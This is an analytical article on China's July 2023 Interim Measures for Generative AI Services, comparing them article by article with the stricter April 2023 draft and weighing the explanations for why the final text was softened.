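# China's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services of July 2023 and how they softened the April draft

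## The April 2023 draft and the objections to it

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are China's first binding rules written for generative AI. Seven government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and data, signed them on 10 July 2023. They were published on 13 July and took effect on 15 August. The CAC alone had issued a draft on 11 April that was considerably stricter on the companies it would have covered. The main question about the rules is how much they were softened, both on paper and in practice.

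Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, which the US company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, runs on a large language model. Engineers train the model on enormous quantities of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well which word is likely to come next. To answer a question, the model predicts one word after another, without checking whether the resulting text is true. Such models learn patterns from text that is partly wrong, as Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, pointed out in the project's forum on the draft, *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* A likely continuation may therefore be false, such as an invented court case or a wrong date. Engineers can make these errors, called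 hallucinations, rarer, but in 2023 nobody could promise to eliminate them.

### The regulator and its earlier rules

The CAC has held primary authority over online content since 2014. In *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a study of how China balances regulation and innovation, Kobe University law professor Kawashima (川島, 2025) describes the agency as the government side of the Communist Party's propaganda apparatus, concerned mainly with managing online opinion.

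By 2023 China already had rules to build on. Since 2018 it had required a security assessment from internet services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". *要点解析丨《生成式人工智能服务管理办法(征求意见稿)》(双语)*, a bilingual note from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, lists forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, live streaming and mini-programs among the services in this very wide category. Operators can do the assessment themselves or hire someone to do it. According to Inside Privacy, the blog of the law firm Covington & Burling, it covers how the operator verifies users' identities, protects personal information and reviews content.

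Rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what appears in a news or video feed, took effect in March 2022. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, follows them back to the party's alarm at Toutiao, a news app that used an algorithm instead of an editor to choose each reader's stories. The rules created the algorithm registry, where developers of influential algorithms must file details of how they trained and use them. Rules on "deep synthesis", or synthetic media such as deepfakes, took effect in January 2023 and required labels on generated content. The CAC and two ministries had signed the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared.

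The deep synthesis rules already covered chatbots on paper, so a new draft three months later looked odd. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, attributed it in the DigiChina forum to a change in how people were using the technology. Officials had written the earlier rules with faked video and audio in mind, and labeling a chatbot's output does little when it gives a bad answer to a political question. Sheehan also thought the CAC had rushed the draft. Kawashima disagrees and thinks its provisions on pre-training and data annotation reflect long preparation. If he is right, haste is a less likely explanation for the draft's most absolute demands.

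### What the draft asked of providers

The draft had 21 articles, which DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) gives in Chinese and English. The draft placed nearly all the duties on the "provider", an organisation or person offering a generative AI service, including through an API, which lets another company's software use the model. Most of the objections concerned four of the draft's demands.

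| Article | Demand on the provider |
|---|---|
| 4 | Generated content "shall be true and accurate", with measures to prevent false information |
| 6 | A security assessment submitted to the CAC, and an algorithm filing, before offering any service to the public |
| 7 | Training data whose truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity the provider can guarantee |
| 15 | Filtering of any non-compliant output that users report or the provider finds, and retraining or similar steps within three months to stop it recurring |

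Article 6 did more than extend the older rules. Under the 2018 provisions, as Zhong Lun describes them, an operator submits its assessment report to cyberspace and police authorities at city level or above. Under the 2022 rules, it files its algorithm within ten working days of starting the service. The draft would have required operators to submit the assessment to the national regulator and, as worded, to file the algorithm before launch. It also treated every public generative AI service as able to sway opinion, even one that only drew logos.

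Article 5 made providers responsible for output as if they had written it. Other articles required them to collect users' real identities, forbade them to build profiles from what users typed, and required them to describe their training data and underlying algorithms when the authorities asked. Where no existing law set a penalty, the fine for serious or uncorrected breaches ran from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,450 to $14,500), which is trivial for a large technology company. The same article also included a more serious penalty, the power to order a service to suspend or shut down.

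### Why critics thought the guarantees impossible

Article 4 required companies to adopt measures against false information and to ensure that generated content was true and accurate. A company can show an inspector what measures it adopted, but it cannot ensure that every answer from a language model is true. Kawashima points out that a strict reading would have prohibited any hallucination by a service on the market. The accuracy requirement also suited some products badly, since it is unclear what would make a generated picture of a dragon accurate.

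The guarantee on training data was hard to meet because developers collect text and images from millions of websites, far more than people could check line by line. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, called the standard potentially impossible for that reason, and saw the same difficulty in the draft's ban on data that infringes intellectual property. The four required qualities also conflict, since a diverse collection will include novels, quarrels and contradictory accounts of the same event, which cannot all be true. Even perfect data would not have solved the problem in Article 4, because a model trained only on true sentences can still recombine their parts into a false one.

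Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a member of OpenAI's board, acknowledged in the DigiChina forum that strict data rules might push Chinese teams to build better filters. But she thought they would more likely struggle to gather enough data to keep up with foreign competitors, because the supply of text already limited the best models.

The three-month deadline was better suited to correcting a web page than to repairing a model, which has no stored sentence to delete. A model's output depends on all its weights together, and further training makes an unwanted answer less likely without ruling it out, especially when users can ask the same question in many ways. Many providers could not have retrained anything, because they rented another firm's model through an API. In *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation*, Sun and Zeng describe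 a related problem with free, openly released models. These often come without full disclosure of their training data, and several contributors may have modified them in turn, so a company using one could hardly vouch for the data.

How much this would have mattered depends on how literally the CAC meant the draft. Article 15 left room for methods other than retraining, and the draft never defined "false information". Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, expected the rules to work at first mainly as a deterrent, pushing companies to find ways to keep their models politically in line. A regulator can keep an impossible standard if it does not intend to punish every error, but companies would always be in breach and would depend on its leniency.

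### Who objected, and what they proposed

Most companies' submissions to the CAC are not public, so Sun and Zeng had to infer their likely content from what firms and lawyers said in public. MLex's *China's draft generative AI rules could dampen AI progress* reported industry complaints of "daunting obligations", and Fortune (2023) later wrote that technology companies had found the draft too restrictive.

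The most specific objections on record come from a conference at Renmin University in Beijing about two weeks after the draft appeared, which Kawashima reports from the organisers' summary. Wu Mengyi, a vice president of Baidu, the search company that had just launched the chatbot Ernie, said that requiring accurate content clashed with the way generative AI works. She proposed that regulators in this early phase target illegal uses instead of accuracy. Cheng Ying, a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), raised much the same objection to blanket demands for truthful training data and output.

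Cheng's objection is more telling than Baidu's because it shows that the technical case against the draft also came from inside the state. Baidu had an obvious commercial interest, but CAICT is a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and by Sheehan's account its experts had worked closely with the CAC on AI rules.

Sun and Zeng report that a group of seven Chinese scholars proposed dropping the presumption that every generative AI service can sway public opinion, and requiring a security assessment only for those that actually can.

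Other critics objected to how the draft assigned responsibility. Toner argued that Article 5 would make the original developer liable for everything produced through its API, including the results of a client's careless app design. Zhong Lun noted that users had almost no responsibility, and that a provider policing everything its customers typed might end up reading business clients' secrets. In an opinion piece that China Daily (2023) ran on 9 May, the day before comments closed, an associate professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law argued that developers who only collect data and train on it should have no duty to review whether the output is legal. The professor also asked for a final version that would lower the industry's legal and operating costs. China Daily is a state newspaper, so its decision to print the piece, even with the usual disclaimer, suggests that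 criticism of the draft was clearly acceptable.

The draft's scope also caused confusion. The common English translation of Article 2 seems to cover all research and development. Sun and Zeng think that translation is misleading, and read the Chinese as covering development only where it leads to a service for the public. Zhong Lun also thought the draft probably didn't cover in-house use and scientific research. On their reading, the July text's express exemption for such work confirmed a limit already in the draft, so it should count for less as a concession.

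### From the April draft to the July text

Conditions had been shifting in the industry's favour by the time the CAC weighed these comments. During 2021 the authorities had brought a wave of antitrust cases against Alibaba, Tencent and other internet platforms. Share prices fell, and strict Covid controls hurt growth further. By spring 2022, in Kawashima's account, the leadership had turned back towards growth and jobs. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train large models. That December the party's annual economic conference named AI a priority for 2023.

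On 28 April 2023, while the consultation was still open, the Politburo, the party's top policymaking body, met to discuss the economy. It called for an environment that favours innovation and for attention to both developing general-purpose AI and preventing risks.

Comments closed on 10 May. The CAC approved a text on 23 May, 13 days later and six weeks after the draft came out. Six other bodies joined the CAC in signing the Measures on 10 July, after another 48 days: the National Development and Reform Commission, the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security, and the National Radio and Television Administration.

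This follows a routine that Sheehan reconstructs from the earlier rules. An outside event, in this case ChatGPT, creates a problem, and the priorities of Xi Jinping and the party determine how that problem is defined. Academics, think tanks, journalists and company lobbyists argue over remedies, and the ministries settle the text. The CAC writes the draft, often with help from experts at other ministries' institutes, and adds those ministries as co-signatories at the end so that they have a stake in the rules and help enforce them. Neither the cabinet nor the legislature had taken part in the earlier AI rules, and Sheehan found no sign that Xi had managed their details.

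The CAC explained the July text in an official Q&A, which survives in reposts such as the Fushun Public Security Bureau's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*. It gives three reasons for the rules: to carry out the instructions of Xi and the party leadership, to promote the healthy development of generative AI while dealing with harms such as false information and bias, and to put existing laws into effect. It quotes the Politburo's line of 28 April under the first reason. It does not mention the April draft or explain the changes to it.

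### Why the text softened

Any explanation therefore rests on inference, though some of the inferences are better supported than others.

Expert and industry pressure is the best-supported explanation, because the edits match the complaints. The July text drops the guarantees of truth and the three-month deadline, and it limits the security assessment to services with public opinion attributes, as the seven scholars had asked. In *平衡与发展*, a commentary written the day after publication, Duan, Cai and Jin (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, conclude that the regulators had broadly taken up public and industry feedback. They based this on the published text rather than first-hand knowledge of the deliberations. Still, the CAC is unlikely to have arrived at so many of the critics' amendments independently.

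The economic setting helps explain why the CAC gave way so quickly, which pressure from critics does not explain. Kawashima thinks it highly likely that the Politburo's line prompted the change, and notes that the line mentions development and innovation before risk. The order of words in a party slogan is weak evidence. The official questions and answers are stronger evidence, because in them the CAC presents the finished rules as a way of carrying out that line. The chip controls are harder to connect to particular edits. Duan and colleagues treat them as the background to the clauses promoting domestic technology, which is plausible, but nobody has produced a document linking them to the lighter duties on providers.

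The remaining possible explanation is bargaining between agencies. Kawashima presumes that other ministries and officials who wanted faster AI development strongly resisted the draft, and he takes the six added signatures as partial confirmation. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, according to Sheehan, the CAC had also drafted the recommendation and deep synthesis rules alone, then published them with three and two co-signatories respectively. The 2023 measures differed in having more co-signatories, including bodies responsible for growth and research. Cheng's remarks show that an institute under one future signatory disliked the draft, but no ministry's own objections are on the public record. Kawashima also raises the possibility that the army backed the supporters of faster AI development because it wants military AI.

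The dates do not show who softened the draft either. If the text of 23 May was already the softened version, as Kawashima assumes, the CAC made the concessions within two weeks of the deadline for comments, and any bargaining with the ministries had happened by then. If the ministries rewrote the text during the seven weeks before signature, they played a larger part than the public record shows.

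## Who the July 2023 text covers and what it asks of providers

The July text has 24 articles, up from 21 in the April draft, and the drafters reworded nearly everything they kept. The comparison below covers the clauses that matter most to a company with a service on the market. It pairs them as Zhong Lun's side-by-side edition of the two Chinese texts does.

| April draft | July text | Effect |
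|---|---|---|
| Art. 2, scope | Art. 2 | Drops "research and development"; exempts bodies that offer nothing to the public |
| Art. 4(1), banned content | Art. 4(1) | Keeps the ban, but on "false and harmful" information instead of all false information |
| Art. 4(4), accuracy | Art. 4(5) | Replaces a guarantee with a duty to improve |
| Art. 7(4), training data | Art. 7(4) | Replaces a guarantee with a duty to improve |
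| Art. 5, producer's responsibility | Art. 9 | Keeps the responsibility; adds service agreements |
| Art. 9, real names | None | Drops the duty |
| Art. 10, addiction | Art. 10 | Protects minors only |
| Art. 11, user data | Art. 11 | Drops the ban on profiling |
| Art. 15, repeated output | Art. 14 | Drops the three-month deadline; keeps retraining as one remedy; adds a report to the authorities |

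### Which services fall under the rules

Both the April draft and the July text apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 of the draft already included the words "to the public" (公众), although The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) calls them an important addition. DigiChina's English version of the draft seems to cover all research and development, so a reader could easily think that the limit to public services was added in July.

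The actual changes are smaller. The drafters deleted "research and development", leaving only the provision of services. They also added a paragraph exempting companies, industry associations, universities, research institutes, public cultural institutions and professional bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Even if the draft never covered such bodies, as Sun and Zeng argue, a company's lawyers could not rely on that in April. In *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) expected the express exemption to lighten the burden considerably during a model's development and to reassure firms that use AI for internal work. But a laboratory planning a public launch still has to gather its data with Article 7 in mind, because the duties on training data will presumably apply once it becomes a provider.

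The July text also defines the technology slightly more narrowly. The draft covered anything that generates content from "algorithms, models, or rules", which is broad enough to include a program that fills in a weather-report template. The July text refers to models and related technologies. It no longer lists computer code among the outputs, but the list ends in "etc.", so a coding assistant probably still counts. Another new paragraph gives precedence to any separate state rules on news, film and artistic work, which The China Project thought might lead to tighter control of those fields.

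Neither text defines "the public", and the official Q&A only repeats the wording of Article 2. A week after the rules took effect, Xie and Zhao (2023), also lawyers at Han Kun, addressed the question in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. They consider a product sold to consumers clearly covered. One sold to businesses may also be covered if the business customer offers it to an open-ended public, for example as a customer-service bot. A trial version can be covered once enough people are testing it. A company that calls another firm's model through an API, or wraps that model in its own product, may also be a provider.

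The Measures also cover firms that offer their models through an API, because Article 22 expressly includes services provided through programming interfaces. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) concludes that both the developer of a model and the company deploying it could be providers, and predicts that the authorities will decide case by case. The Measures don't divide the duties between them. Toner's complaint about the draft, that it would make a developer responsible for its clients' careless app design, therefore still applies.

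The fullest English comparison of the two versions is Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, published as a sequel to their analysis of the draft. They cite an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that supported exempting in-house use, as well as the supply of the technology from one exempt organisation to another. The opinion is a useful hint for companies that sell only to other companies, but it doesn't bind inspectors. Sun and Zeng also point out that the older rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis apply whether the customer is a person, a business or the public, so a service can fall outside the Interim Measures and still have to follow those rules.

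Services from abroad fall under the rules if the public in China can use them. Sun and Zeng present this reach as a July change, but their June analysis had already found it in the draft, which applied based on where the public was, not where the company was. The July text adds a means of enforcement. Under Article 20, the CAC must have the relevant bodies take "technical measures" against non-compliant foreign services, which Duan and colleagues understand to include blocking websites and apps. The problem was already a practical one, because although ChatGPT did not accept registrations from China, sellers on the shopping site Taobao were offering logins soon after its release.

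Duan and colleagues add that a Chinese company that builds a foreign model into its own public product must itself comply, and that the authorities can penalise it if it doesn't. More than two years later, Li Jun (2025), in another Han Kun commentary, *企业使用者视角下*, still found no clear test for when a service counts as foreign, and blamed complicated technology and opaque commercial arrangements.

### Accuracy and banned content

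The April draft required generated content to be "true and accurate". Article 4(5) of the July text instead requires providers to take effective measures, based on the characteristics of the type of service, to make the service more transparent and its output more accurate and reliable. This moves providers from what lawyers call a duty of result, which they would breach if the content were false however hard they had tried, towards a duty of effort, like a doctor's duty to provide competent treatment but not a cure.

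Sun and Zeng describe this as a shift from outcome-based to conduct-based obligations, and the London law firm Slaughter and May similarly describes a process-based standard in *Full steam ahead China publishes interim generative AI measures*. Both are right about the direction, although the word "effective" means results still matter somewhat, because a provider whose measures improved nothing would struggle to call them effective. But the text sets no error rate or baseline, and a single wrong answer no longer proves a breach.

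Because the duty depends on the type of service, regulators can now expect more accuracy from a service answering legal questions than from a picture generator. But this flexibility also means a company can't tell from Article 4(5) how much checking is enough.

The drafters still required providers to prevent banned content, rather than only to try. Under Article 4(1), services must not generate material that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent or obscene. The drafters dropped the April draft's vague category of content that "may upset economic order or social order" and tied the list to what laws and administrative regulations already prohibit. They also expanded the political prohibitions to cover content that harms national security and interests, the country's image or social stability.

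The July text still bans false information, but more narrowly. The April draft banned it outright, so an invented court case or a wrong date broke two clauses of Article 4. The July text bans information that is 虚假有害, which AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an English copy in a database of AI laws, translates as "fake and harmful". If both words must apply, a harmless mistake falls outside the ban. The China Project paraphrases the new wording as a call to reduce harmful false information, which is too mild because the Chinese wording is 不得生成, "must not generate".

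The duty on socialist core values also became easier to meet. Under the draft, generated content had to reflect those values, which on a strict reading included recipes and spreadsheet formulas. The July text requires those who provide and use the services to uphold the values. Sun and Zeng note that the word "use" extends the duty to users, who had almost no duties under the draft.

The July text stopped requiring providers to guarantee accuracy but still required them to guarantee that their services would not produce prohibited content, which the CAC was set up to control. Providers cannot honour either guarantee, because no developer can promise that a language model will never produce a banned sentence, for much the same reason that none can promise it will never get a fact wrong. Commenting on a court ruling in a Zhejiang legal newspaper (2026), Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua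 University, described the requirements as a duty of result for prohibited content and a duty of means for accuracy.

### Training data

Article 7 similarly requires providers to take effective measures to raise the quality of their training data and strengthen its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity, whereas the April draft required them to guarantee those four properties. A developer can meet this by removing duplicates, filtering out known hoaxes and adding better sources, even if millions of doubtful pages remain. The conflict between truth and diversity also becomes manageable, since a developer only has to improve both.

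The intellectual property rule changed more subtly. The April draft prohibited training data that contained infringing content, so one pirated novel among millions of documents would have put the whole collection in breach. The July text prohibits providers from infringing intellectual property rights that others lawfully hold. The prohibition is still absolute, but it now applies to the provider's conduct, and it leaves open whether training on a protected work without permission is infringement.

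The July text expanded one of the draft's demands. The draft made providers responsible for the lawful origin of their data, and the July text also requires the base model, the general-purpose model on which a company builds its product, to have a lawful source. Many smaller firms build on models that others have trained, but Article 7 doesn't explain what makes a model's source lawful. The final item of Article 7 also lets any competent department add requirements, whereas the draft gave that power only to the CAC. Regulators could therefore use technical standards to restore some of the precision that the drafters had removed, and they later did so in part.

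### Correcting bad output

Commentators mention the removal of the three-month deadline more than any other concession, and several overstate it. Sun and Zeng write that Article 14 "merely" requires providers to stop generating illegal content, stop transmitting it, remove it and report it. The Chinese text also requires providers to correct the problem through "model optimization training" or similar measures. The China Project notes that retraining remains one option among several but presents the choice as new, although the draft had also allowed other methods.

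The July text changed the deadline and also narrowed the kind of output that triggers the duty. The draft's Article 15 applied to any output that did not conform to the rules, and since those rules required accuracy, every factual error that a user reported would have started a three-month repair. Article 14 of the July text applies to illegal content. Providers don't have to retrain a model because of complaints about ordinary errors, but they still have to deal with those complaints, because Article 15 of the July text requires a convenient complaints channel, published time limits for replies and an answer to the person who complained.

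The required repair is also less demanding. The draft required providers to prevent the output from recurring. The July text requires them to "rectify" the problem, so a provider that makes a serious attempt may comply even if the output comes back in another form.

In return, the July text requires providers to report more to the authorities. The draft did not require them to report bad output, so a company could have fixed its model without telling the authorities. Article 14 requires a report whenever a provider discovers illegal content, with no exception for minor cases. The draft also required providers to suspend or cut off users who broke the law or violated business ethics or social morality, for instance by sending spam. The July text covers only illegal activity and lets the provider start with a warning or a limit on functions, but the provider must keep records and report the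 user.

Li Aijun, who heads an institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, is more optimistic. In *财经三人谈*, a newspaper panel on the new rules, Li (2023) likens Article 14 to a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it follows set steps. A regulator may well treat prompt removal and an honest report as a reason for leniency. But Article 14 doesn't guarantee this, and the absolute ban in Article 4(1) has no exception for providers that remove the content afterwards.

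### Users' data and the provider's responsibility

The July text drops the draft's requirement that providers collect users' real identities. Duan and colleagues suggest this is because most services were private chat rather than publication, and because a company supplying a model through an API may have no way to check who is typing. They warn that providers may still have to verify identities under other rules on internet information services. The draft had based the requirement on the Cybersecurity Law, which remained in force, so deleting the clause removed the blanket duty but did not give users a right to anonymity.

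The July text also dropped the ban on profiling users from what they type, which Sun and Zeng read as giving providers more freedom to do so. The draft had also forbidden providers to share user input with others unless a law or regulation provided otherwise. The July text forbids sharing it "illegally", which Duan and colleagues think permits sharing with the user's consent. They expect companies to have more room to improve their models with customers' conversations. But Article 11 adds a ban on collecting unnecessary personal information, and it requires providers to handle requests from people who want to see or copy their data.

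Article 10 of the July text requires "effective" measures against excessive reliance or addiction among minors. The draft required "appropriate" measures for all users, so minors gained slightly firmer protection, which Li praises, but adults lost theirs. The clause against discrimination likewise changed from "measures" to "effective measures". The same phrase weakened the duty of accuracy but made these two duties a little stricter. The drafters also added health to the forbidden grounds of discrimination and removed race (种族) while keeping ethnicity (民族). AGORA's English copy does not reflect the removal.

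Providers remain responsible as producers of content. The draft had called them by a new and undefined term, "producer of the generated content". Article 9 replaces it with "producer of online information content", which Sun and Zeng trace to 2019 CAC rules on people and organisations that make and publish material online. They note that the term fits awkwardly, because a user's request prompts a chatbot's answer. Using a familiar term makes the provider's position somewhat clearer but hardly reduces its responsibility.

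Article 9 also requires a service agreement with every registered user. Cai and Zhu, two Zhong Lun lawyers, expect providers to use these agreements to restrict what users do and to pass compliance risks on to them (*Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions on the Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Sun and Zeng are more cautious because the same article leaves the provider legally responsible. An agreement may help a company recover its losses from a customer, but it is no defence against a regulator. Article 12 keeps the April draft's labelling duty for images, video and other generated content almost unchanged.

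### A hospital assistant and a public chatbot

Suppose a hospital runs an AI assistant for its own staff, and a company runs a chatbot open to anyone in China. Each system gives the wrong start date for a vaccination campaign and produces a passage inciting ethnic hatred. Staff at both organisations discover the outputs on 1 September 2023. The consequences depend on whether the April draft or the July text is in force.

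| Output | Under the April draft | Under the July text |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, wrong date | Outside the rules on Sun and Zeng's reading; on the broader English reading, treated like the chatbot | Outside the rules |
| Hospital, banned passage | The same uncertainty | Outside the rules, though other laws still apply |
| Chatbot, wrong date | A breach; filter it and prevent a repeat by 1 December | Normally no breach if the company took effective measures to improve accuracy |
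| Chatbot, banned passage | A breach; filter it and prevent a repeat by 1 December | A breach; stop and remove it promptly, correct the cause, report it |

The draft gives the chatbot company 91 calendar days if the count starts on the day of discovery, but it never specified the starting day. If a user had reported the passage on 22 August and the company had confirmed it only on 1 September, a regulator counting from the user's report would have expected the repair by 22 November, nine days earlier. If the chatbot repeated the passage after the deadline, the company would have missed a fixed date. Under the July text, a regulator would have to argue that the company had acted too slowly or done too little, but would already know about the passage from the company's own report.

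The difference is larger for the wrong date, because chatbots constantly make such mistakes. Under the draft, each mistake that somebody noticed would have started another three-month period, and the company would have had dozens or thousands of these periods running at once.

The hospital is exempt only while it uses the assistant internally. If it adds the assistant to an app for patients, it is probably offering a service to the public and would then have the same duties as the chatbot's provider. If it rents the model from a software firm, that firm has to work out whether selling to a hospital counts as serving the public, which Article 2 doesn't settle.

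## Promotion of development and supervision by class in the July 2023 text

The April draft had one article supporting the industry. It backed domestic innovation, wider use and international cooperation in basic AI technologies such as algorithms, and encouraged giving priority to "secure and trustworthy" software, tools, computing and data. The July text has three supportive articles and adds two statements about supervision. These additions make the text friendlier to the industry, but it is less clear how much they help companies.

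### Encouragement without obligations

Article 3 gives development and security equal weight and commits the state to encouraging innovation in generative AI. Article 5 encourages its use in every industry, says applications should produce "positive and healthy" content, and supports cooperation between companies, universities, research institutes and cultural institutions. Article 6, based on the draft's supportive article, adds chips to the technologies that China wants to develop itself. It also promotes shared computing power, platforms for public training data and the orderly opening of public data.

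Article 6 responds to shortages of chips and training data. Angela Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, writes in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the American company Nvidia had over 90% of the market for the chips used to train large models. Zhang also cites an estimate that 56% of websites are in English and only 1.5% in Chinese. Platforms such as Alibaba and Tencent keep much of their content closed to other developers. According to The China Project, open datasets would also help companies comply with Article 7, which requires lawfully sourced training data.

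The April draft encouraged priority use of secure and trustworthy technology. Article 6 of the July text encourages its use without mentioning priority, and adds chips to the technologies listed. Neither text defines "secure and trustworthy".

Companies cannot enforce the promotional provisions in Articles 3, 5 and 6, which use verbs such as "encourage", "support" and "promote" and name no agency, budget or deadline. A start-up cannot rely on Article 6 if a public computing centre turns it away, and a city does not breach the article by keeping its data closed. The penalties in Article 21 apply only to providers.

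Computing power and data did become more available, but Article 6 may have had little to do with it. Zhang reports that Beijing had released 59 training datasets from 26 organisations by late August 2023, but the city had announced that policy in May, before the Measures were issued. The Ministry of Science and Technology approved 25 public computing platforms in 2023, and by March 2024 at least 17 city governments had reportedly promised start-ups vouchers for computing time. The national project to build data centres in western China dates from 2022. Article 6 seems to repeat existing industrial policy rather than start these programmes.

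The July text also lists the Science and Technology Progress Law among the statutes it implements. This law dates from 1993, supports research and innovation, and falls mainly under the Ministry of Science and Technology. The April draft had named only the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The addition gives officials a statutory reason to weigh innovation when they apply the rules, but it gives companies no new right.

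The draft's only stated purpose was the healthy development and standardised use of generative AI. Article 1 of the final text also adds national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations. Commentators pay less attention to this addition, but it shows that the drafters strengthened the language of control as well as support.

### Inclusive and prudent supervision

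Article 3 requires "inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎) supervision, a phrase already standard in Chinese policy on new industries. In *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, an article on the legal logic of the approach, Liu Quan (刘权, 2022) describes it as a shifting balance between efficiency and safety. The government gives a new kind of business time to develop and room to make mistakes, and intervenes in proportion to the risk to the public.

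The State Council, China's cabinet, included the phrase in a regulation on the business environment that took effect on 1 January 2020. Article 55, as Liu quotes it, requires government departments to supervise new technologies, industries and business models in this way. A party plan on the rule of law in January 2021 and the five-year plan of March 2021 also used the phrase. State Council regulations outrank ministry rules, so the duty already applied to government regulators when the CAC published its April draft, which did not mention it.

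The formula had not protected companies from sudden changes of policy. The 2020 regulation had been in force for ten months when the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company. That began the crackdown on internet platforms, which by Zhang's account reduced their value by over $1 trillion. Liu himself warns that such flexible supervision can make regulation unpredictable. He recommends open decision-making, formal trials and stronger checks on regulators, none of which the July text provides.

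### Supervision by class and grade

Article 3 also calls for supervision "by class and grade" (分类分级), meaning rules that vary with a service's type and level of risk. The China Project notes that China had already applied this idea to data, algorithms and internet platforms. The car industry had the most detailed data rules, because the government saw a security risk in what cars record and manufacturers wanted clear requirements.

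Shenzhen and Shanghai extended the idea to AI in 2022. Their local rules require high-risk applications to be assessed in advance, and the rest to be disclosed and then monitored. According to Zhang, neither city explained how to tell which applications are high-risk.

The July text also sets no levels of risk. Duan and colleagues suggest that its wording may have been inspired by the European Union's draft AI Act, which divided AI systems into four such levels. Article 16 leaves classification to the "relevant national departments", which are to write rules or guidelines suited to the technology and to its use in particular sectors. It gives them no deadline. It also sets no common criteria and names no body to settle disagreements, so the education ministry and the broadcasting regulator could grade the same model differently.

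Postponing the classes made sense while nobody knew how people would use the technology, but it meant that in August 2023 there was no low-risk class for a company with a harmless product. Regulators have since written rules for particular types of service, such as the April 2026 measures on humanlike AI companions that a University of Cologne blog describes.

### Which services need a security assessment

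Article 6 of the April draft would have required providers to apply to the CAC for a security assessment before offering any generative AI service to the public. Article 17 of the July text requires an assessment and an algorithm filing only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a distinction that took effect at once.

Zhong Lun's comparison of the two texts also shows that the drafters made smaller edits, deleting the word "before" and the requirement to apply to the CAC. They replaced the reference to the 2018 assessment rules with "relevant state provisions", which lets regulators introduce a tougher assessment without amending the Measures. Lawyers whom Zhang cites found in October 2023 that the assessment for generative AI was notably stricter than the one for ordinary online services and took considerable time.

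The value of the concession depends on how many services fall into the category. When the 2018 rules appeared, the China Media Project took them to cover any online service that could affect the news cycle, set the public agenda or support collective action. On that reading, a service can fall into the category even if its users have never organised anything.

A service can also enter the category after its launch. DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018) explains that operators must assess themselves when they launch a service and again when they expand its functions. A picture generator might need no assessment until its owner adds a public gallery with comments.

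A general chatbot almost certainly qualifies under Article 17, since it can answer questions about news and politics for millions of people. A program that removes the background from product photographs probably doesn't. Writing assistants are harder to classify, because users can publish the output and the article doesn't list the services covered or set a minimum number of users.

Zhang expects the narrower requirement to help small start-ups in particular. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes the security review as covering public-facing services in general. This misstates the wording, but the difference hardly matters for a company launching a chatbot.

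### Whether Article 17 creates a licence

Zhang calls Article 17 a licensing requirement and considers China the first and only country to impose one on such services. Duan and colleagues found in July 2023 that no law or regulation required a licence for generative AI as such. Article 23 supports their reading, because it separately requires providers to obtain any licence that laws and administrative regulations prescribe. Duan and colleagues take these to include telecommunications and online video licences.

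The Measures are a departmental rule, which ministries issue on their own authority, and China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let ministries create licences through such rules. The Measures could therefore lawfully require an assessment and a filing, but not a permit.

In practice, a filing can still work like a permit if the regulator can withhold it and a company dares not launch without it. Zhang relies partly on such practice, including the CAC's approval of the first 11 firms on 31 August 2023. She is right if the CAC does decide who may launch, but Article 17 does not explicitly give it that power.

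### Inspections, blocking and penalties

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Information for the authorities | Art. 17: data, labelling rules, algorithms | Art. 19: much the same, plus technical help for inspectors |
| Foreign services | No separate clause | Art. 20: technical measures such as blocking |
| Penalties where other laws set none | Art. 20: warning, public criticism, order to correct; then a fine and suspension or termination | Art. 21: warning, public criticism, order to correct; then suspension |

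Duan and colleagues count the removal of the draft's Article 17 as a relaxation, because it had required providers to give detailed information about their models. Article 19 of the July text still requires most of that information. Providers no longer have to describe the quality of their training data or the amount of data labelled by hand, but they must now give inspectors the necessary technical and data support. Officials and outside assessors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential, a protection the draft lacked.

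Article 20 gave the CAC an explicit basis for restricting access to chatbots, which the authorities were already doing. By February 2023, Zhang notes, they had forbidden Tencent and Ant Group to integrate ChatGPT into their platforms. About two weeks before the Measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store on official orders.

The penalties became milder on paper. The draft's fine, at most 100,000 yuan, disappeared, and so did the power to terminate a service.

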